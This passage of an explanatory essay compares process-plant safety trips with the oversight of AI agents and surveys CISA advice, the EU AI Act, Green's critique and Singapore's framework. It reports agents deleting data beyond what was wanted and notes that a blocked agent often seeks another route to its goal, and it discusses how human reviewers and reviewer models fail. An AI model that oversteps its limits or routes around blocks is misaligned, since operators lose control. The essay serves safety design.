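Take a vessel that must never overfill. In normal operation, the control system adjusts a feed valve to keep the vessel half full. If the level reaches 80%, an alarm tells the operator to act. If it rises by one percentage point a minute, the operator has ten minutes before it reaches 90%, where the protection takes over:

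1. Three level sensors, separate from the one the control system uses, report to a dedicated safety computer.
2. If at least two of them read 90% or more, the safety computer cuts the power to a small valve that supplies air to a shut-off valve on the feed pipe.
3. The air escapes, and a spring closes the shut-off valve.

The shut-off valve closes because it no longer has the air pressure to stay open, even if the control system is still sending the command "open". It also closes if the power or the air supply fails. It stays closed until the level has fallen and someone resets it. A trip like this could have cut off the feed to the blocked column at Milford Haven, whatever the valve display showed.

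Requiring two sensors out of three prevents one faulty sensor from shutting the plant for no reason, and still works if one sensor fails to respond. If each sensor has an independent chance *p* of missing a high level, the chance that at least two miss it is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

With *p* at 1%, this is about 0.03%. But if the shut-off valve sticks 1% of the time, the whole trip fails about that often, and adding sensors would barely help. The sensors can also fail together, for instance if the same deposit blocks all three.

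Engineers then combine the failure rates of the layers. Suppose the control system lets the level rise too far once in ten years, the operator fails to respond to one alarm in ten, and the trip fails one time in 100. If those failures are independent, the vessel overfills once in 10,000 years. If a flood of alarms keeps the operator from responding at all, it overfills once in 1,000 years. Without the trip, it would overfill once in 100 years even if the operator responded to nine alarms in ten.

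The one-in-ten failure rate for the operator is close to the best that a plant may claim for an ordinary alarm. *Alarm system management procedures*, a forum post that summarises EEMUA's guidance, explains that a company claiming a lower rate must treat the alarm and the operator together as a safety system. The alarm must then meet a formal reliability standard and be independent of the process controls. Even one in ten can be too optimistic, and *Demystifying alarm management standards*, a vendor's white paper, warns that some plants assume an unrealistic failure rate for operators, especially where there are more alarms than anyone can manage.

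Few organisations do this calculation for the people who supervise their agents. Anthropic's testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands, and 95% of those that auto mode missed. An engineer who used those numbers in the calculation would hardly count the human reviewer as a layer of protection.

Maintenance staff sometimes have to bypass the trip, and plants control this with permits and time limits. Running the trip on a separate computer doesn't help if an attacker can reach that computer. In 2017, malware known as Triton got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. A safeguard needs to be independent of whatever might cause the accident. For an AI agent, that includes the agent's network connections and credentials.

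### Official advice on AI in industrial plants

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published voluntary advice for companies that want to use AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart led the work on *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025). The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because they can be unreliable and invent information.

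According to the document, predictive models, such as those that spot early signs of wear, typically work alongside sensors and controllers, while language models and agents mostly work on the business network with data exported from the plant. The agencies recommend that the plant send data out so that the AI never needs a standing connection into it. This enforces least privilege through the way the systems are connected, because a model that only receives a copy of the pressure readings can't open a valve, even if someone manipulates it.

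For AI that does control equipment, the agencies advise limiting what it can do without human involvement, since a problem may escalate before the operators notice it. They suggest requiring a person to intervene in certain cases, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or conflicts with a separate sensor's. They also advise the company to decide in advance when the plant will stop using the AI and return to ordinary automation or manual control.

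Much of the rest addresses problems that Bainbridge described. The agencies warn that staff may lose the skills they will need when the AI fails, and recommend training them to check its output against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and their own senses. They want companies to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults, the same kind of ratio that undermined the sepsis alerts. They also want logs to identify the AI separately from any person or machine, so investigators can tell who did what.

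The person in the loop is the weak point. CISA and its partners list maintaining operators' training as one benefit of human involvement, but someone who only approves recommendations gets little practice at running a plant. Their advice also doesn't specify how much time the person needs. Bainbridge is more useful on timing. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If nobody can build a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. A manual shutdown can work where the operator has several minutes, but she favored automatic shutdown even then if stopping is simple and cheap.

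The agencies later recommended keeping agents to low-risk tasks, which leaves even less room for one that moves valves. When CISA (2026) announced this advice in May, it warned that agents could gain privileges they should not have, behave unexpectedly, and make it unclear who is accountable.

### AI that already controls equipment

A few companies have let AI run industrial equipment directly, within tight limits. In 2018 Google described a system that controlled the cooling of its data centres. Every five minutes, the AI read thousands of sensors and chose new settings that it predicted would save energy while meeting safety constraints. The local control system checked the settings against its own constraints before applying them, and operators could switch to ordinary control at any time. In 2022 Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, reported that its AI had run part of a distillation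 process at a chemical plant for 35 days, adjusting valves that operators had set by hand. The plant's owner later adopted the AI permanently.

Both systems count as agents in a narrow sense, but they could choose only from a short list of settings on equipment that engineers understood well, and they did not read text that could contain a prompt injection. They are good evidence that AI can hold real authority over a well-defined process, but not that a general-purpose agent could safely do the same.

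More recent projects are harder to assess because they are described in such broad terms. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. A tool that "manages" a grid might draw a chart or open a circuit breaker, and the two need entirely different supervision. In *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (Larson, 2026), Mark Robens of Siemens Energy, which sells control systems for power stations, says AI's usefulness there depends on trusted control and cybersecurity. Assessing any such product requires knowing which commands the equipment will accept from it without a person's approval.

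### Where the comparison with software agents fails

Engineers can build an overfill trip because they know how the vessel can fail, what physical quantity to measure and at what level to act. A general software agent can go wrong in far more ways. No sensor measures whether the user wanted a particular deletion, and the same command may be routine on one server and disastrous on another. Designers can still build trips for the few failures they can specify. For example, they can cap the number of records an agent may delete in an hour or set a maximum dose for any order. These trips would not have caught the browser agent's invented price or a fraudulent message to a customer.

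Unlike liquid behind a closed valve, a blocked agent often looks for another way to finish its task. A designer who blocks one route to a harmful result therefore has to consider other routes, including some that a more capable model might find later.

Separation is harder to achieve in software, too. The overfill trip has its own sensors, computer and valve, whereas an agent often shares a machine, a network and a set of credentials with the programs that are supposed to restrain it. A single request deleted PocketOS's data and the attached backups because both were on the same volume. A reviewer model may come from the same company as the agent and have been trained on much of the same data, so both may misjudge the same command. Multiplying their failure rates, as a process engineer does for independent layers, would then make the combination look much safer than it is.

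Finally, the vessel has an agreed safe state, with the feed valve shut. Stopping at once isn't always possible, even in industry. An aircraft in flight can't do it, and the Toronto laboratory's stop control deliberately let an injection already under way finish. But before each piece of equipment starts, engineers decide how it should stop. A software agent might be stopped after sending the first of two emails, and the safe place to stop differs between tasks. An organisation can ask the person who sets the task to write down what should happen if the agent stops at any point. If they can't, a person is probably still needed to do the work.

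## The EU's legal duty of human oversight and its critics

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that a person be able to stop some AI systems in a safe state, as engineers require for process plants. It also lists what else a supervisor must be able to do and specifies who must staff the role. Lawmakers wrote these rules before agents were common. Critics doubt that people can do what such duties require.

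### What the provider builds and the deployer staffs

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 14 is mainly about the provider. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires a design that lets people oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to add, or do both. They must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the supervisors must be able to:

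- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it well enough to detect faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a button or similar procedure

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and report serious incidents immediately. It must suspend use of the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *The EU AI Act*, a guide for hospitals by Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026).

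Article 14 requires a human check before action only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. For other systems, the Act does not specify when oversight must happen. An agent could therefore comply without anyone approving its individual actions, provided that live monitoring and a working stop control are enough for the risk.

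### Which systems count as high-risk

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that an agent meets every part of the Act's definition of an AI system. That seems right, since the definition covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy" whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. But Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, or if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III.

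| System | Why it is high-risk | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Medical AI that needs an outside assessment | Regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
| AI for emergency patient triage | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |

The Annex III duties would have applied from August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Companies often replace the model inside an agent, so many exempt agents may become subject to the duties if a new model counts as such a change.

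Most AI medical devices count as high-risk under the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that only a narrow group may fall outside the category, such as certain low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves. Manufacturers lobbied for their products to be governed by medical-device law alone, but the amendment kept the devices under both laws.

A system's category depends largely on the purpose its provider states. An agent sold to check and correct doses is probably a medical device, while one that only copies a signed order into the chart may not be. A car-rental database is not on the list, so the deletion at PocketOS would not have breached Article 14 or 26 even if they had been in force.

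A provider can't easily avoid the duties by describing its product vaguely. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an agent marketed for all kinds of work can count as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. An organisation that gives a general-purpose agent a high-risk job may take on the provider's duties. Adding a person to approve the output does not by itself stop a system from counting as high-risk.

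### An agent that adjusts a town's water pressure

Suppose a water utility lets an agent adjust the pumps and valves in 20 zones of its network, once every five minutes in each zone. Too much pressure can burst a main, and too little can let contaminated water seep in through cracks.

The European Commission's draft treats an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as high-risk, along with a system that adjusts traffic lights to traffic. It excludes systems that only improve efficiency or reduce costs. An agent that keeps water pressure safe is therefore probably high-risk, while one that a utility bought to save electricity probably isn't if other equipment protects the pipes, even though both may send the same commands to the same valves.

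This is a weakness of judging a system by its purpose, because an agent meant to save electricity can also burst a water main. Under the draft, providers should consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm, which gives utilities a reason to install independent protection. But the draft covers only utilities that their national government has formally identified as critical, so a small town's supplier might not be covered.

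The draft is also hard to apply in borderline cases. It classes a system that detects anomalies in an electricity grid as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions, but as not high-risk when a human operator checks the anomalies. One system could easily fit both descriptions. The distinction is difficult to reconcile with the draft's principle that human involvement does not change a system's category.

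This example assumes that the utility's agent is high-risk under the Act. The agent makes 240 changes an hour. At 30 seconds each, an operator would need two hours to approve them, so the utility will have to rely on live monitoring, a stop control and escalation of unusual changes. The utility could test most of what the Act requires, but some tests would provide much stronger evidence than others.

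| Requirement | Possible test | What the result would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in a safe state | Stop the agent at random moments in a simulator and track the pressure | Whether stopping is safe in the simulated conditions |
| Override | Enter a manual setting and see whether the agent changes it back | Whether the operator's setting prevails |
| Detect faults | Plant faults in the simulator and count how many operators notice | A catch rate, though the Act sets no minimum |
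| Interpret output | Ask operators what the agent has just done and why | Whether they understand the cases tested |
| Competence and authority | Check training records, and see whether the night operator can stop the agent without calling a manager | Whether they have the formal authority, but not whether they would use it |
| Awareness of automation bias | Ask operators what it is | Almost nothing about how they behave |

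The first test would probably expose a design problem. If the stop control freezes every valve at three in the morning, the valves will still be at their night-time settings when people start showering at seven. The stop control should instead return control of the network to an ordinary controller that can follow demand, and someone has to build and maintain that controller.

Testing fault detection takes more effort. If operators notice 45 of 50 planted faults, their true detection rate is plausibly between 78% and 97%, which is precise enough to tell a good control room from a bad one. But Article 14 requires the provider to enable supervisors to detect faults, not to show that they do, so a utility whose operators detected 30% might still claim to comply.

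The duty to remain aware of automation bias cannot be relied on to prevent it. Physicians who had taken a 20-hour course in AI still accepted some of the errors planted in its advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act concentrates on providers and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. A better test would have the agent recommend some wrong settings in the simulator and count how many the operators accept, because a supervisor's ability to resist bad advice matters more than knowing the term "automation bias".

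### Guidance still in draft

More precise guidance may follow. Duball, in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, dates the Commission's draft guidelines on classification to 19 May 2026, and the consultation on them ran until 23 June. These guidelines will not be binding and cover only which systems are high-risk. The Commission plans separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements.

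The draft does address agents directly on one point, counting several agents or components as one system if they together serve a high-risk purpose. The utility's supplier could not avoid the duties by splitting its product into separate agents for reading the pressure, planning changes and turning the valves.

A European standard on human oversight is also in preparation. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a listing by the German standards body DIN, gives 7 August as the draft's publication date and 7 October as the deadline for comments. The draft applies across sectors and is mainly for organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service. If the EU formally adopts the standard in support of the Act, providers that follow it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. A standard that required measured catch rates would then do far more for safety than one that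 required only a written oversight plan.

Deployers could use the help. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

### Why a person should be able to intervene

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face, goes further than the Act by opposing the development of any agent that leaves people with no control. It ranks agents by how much control people have given up and argues that the risks to people grow with each step. One of its examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported a large Soviet missile attack. People checked the report against other warning systems and found that there was no attack.

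The best reason for this position is that nobody can list every failure in advance. A person may notice that an action makes no sense even though it breaks no rule, just as the stranger became suspicious of the code from AISI's test agent. People can also be held responsible, which gives them and their employers a reason to be careful.

But in 1980 the staff could consult separate sensors that they knew how to interpret, instead of having to approve one warning after another based on the computer's own summary. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that a supervisor needs knowledge of the system, a sufficient view of its actions, real control and time to act, and that builders and deployers share the duty to provide these. A stop button in an office that is empty at night does not meet that standard.

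The principle also doesn't specify how much control is enough. Codex, for example, writes and runs its own code in a sandbox that limits what the code can affect. Some people would call that human control because a person set the sandbox's limits, while others would want someone to watch the agent work.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies and concluded that people cannot reliably do the checking the policies require. The policies may then do harm, because they let a government adopt a flawed algorithm on the grounds that a person will catch its errors. An official who misses an error can take the blame instead of those who bought or built the system.

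Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to present evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could not proceed without democratic approval. For the water utility, this might mean publishing the results of its planted-fault tests and asking the town council to approve them before the agent operates a valve.

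The evidence on agents mostly supports Green's diagnosis. Anthropic's testers refused only about one in seven dangerous commands, yet a company could have cited their approvals as proof of human oversight. The AI Act partly addresses this problem. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that human oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A provider therefore can't lawfully use a human supervisor as a substitute for meeting those requirements. This protection depends on inspectors checking the system as well as the oversight plan.

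A more practical objection is that an organisation may need to use an agent to find out how well people supervise it. Simulators and staged trials can provide some of the evidence. Utah, which waived its licensing rules for Doctronic, at least started by having physicians approve every renewal. Public approval would also be slow if a utility had to seek it for every software update, but it could be required only for the first use and for major changes, such as a new model or control over more of the network.

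Green wrote about government algorithms, many of which advise an official who makes the final decision. His demand for evidence is more urgent when an agent acts by itself, because the supervisor's mistake may take effect before anyone can appeal.

### Writing limits and tests into the law

Another approach would rely less on the supervisor and require hard limits and automated checks with known error rates, like those used in process plants. For the utility, the law could require a separate controller that keeps the pressure below a fixed maximum whatever the agent requests. The law could also limit the agent's credentials to the 20 zones and require the supplier of any reviewer model to report its catch rate and false alarms on a common set of tests. An inspector could verify these measures much more easily than whether an operator was paying attention.

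However, limits guard only against failures that someone has foreseen. The agent could keep every zone at a safe pressure while drawing water from a source that the health authority had warned about that morning. A reviewer model without the warning could also miss the problem. Someone also has to choose the limits, and a number written into legislation may soon be out of date, as AISI's earlier judgment about internet access was.

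These objections are good reasons to put the numbers in standards that experts can revise and to keep a person responsible for what the limits miss, but not to leave the limits out. Article 14 already allows a provider to build in such safeguards, but it does not specify which ones a water system must have.

### Authority and escalation in 63 public documents

A utility that wanted to compare agents would have trouble finding out how their controls work. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about agents and recorded whether each one described particular controls clearly enough for a reader to understand their role. Of the documents, 46 were research papers, and most of the rest were technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

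| What the document described | Clearly | Partly | Unclear or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tools an agent acts through | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Records of its actions | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Limits on its authority | 17 | 38 | 8 |
| Escalation | 7 | 43 | 13 |
| Recovery from a wrong action | 2 | 38 | 22 |

One further document fell outside the recovery count because the question did not apply to it.

Most documents mentioned escalation, but far fewer explained what triggers it, who receives the case, what evidence that person sees and whether the agent stops in the meantime. Without those details, a utility can't tell whether its night operator will get a warning before the agent moves a valve or a report afterward.

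The numbers don't show how many agents lack these controls. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail, and one person did the main coding, with no independent check of the results. Researchers introducing a test for coding agents also have little reason to describe a company's escalation rules. Shi and DiFranzo found the same imbalance in the 17 documents that were not research papers, but that is a small group.

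Shi and DiFranzo's argument about logs bears directly on Article 26. Investigators can learn from a detailed log exactly how an agent burst a water main, but the log does not stop the agent or repair the pipe, and the people whose homes flooded may not have access to it. Shi and DiFranzo would place a checkpoint just before an action that is consequential or hard to reverse, rather than have someone approve every step. They would also give the checker evidence that did not come only from the agent.

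### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority took a more specific approach in its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Under the framework, organisations should limit in advance what an agent can access and do, make named people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and give users the information and training they need. They should also require human approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action, and regularly check that this oversight still works.

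That last request comes closer to Green's demand for evidence than Articles 14 and 26 do, although it does not require public approval or set a pass mark. The water utility would have to decide which valve changes need a person's consent and find out whether its operators ever refuse a bad one. The framework doesn't depend on a list of high-risk uses, so it would apply to a car-rental database as well as a water network. But PocketOS would have faced no penalty for ignoring the framework's advice on limiting access, while a European water company that neglects its duties under Article 26 after December 2027 risks a fine.
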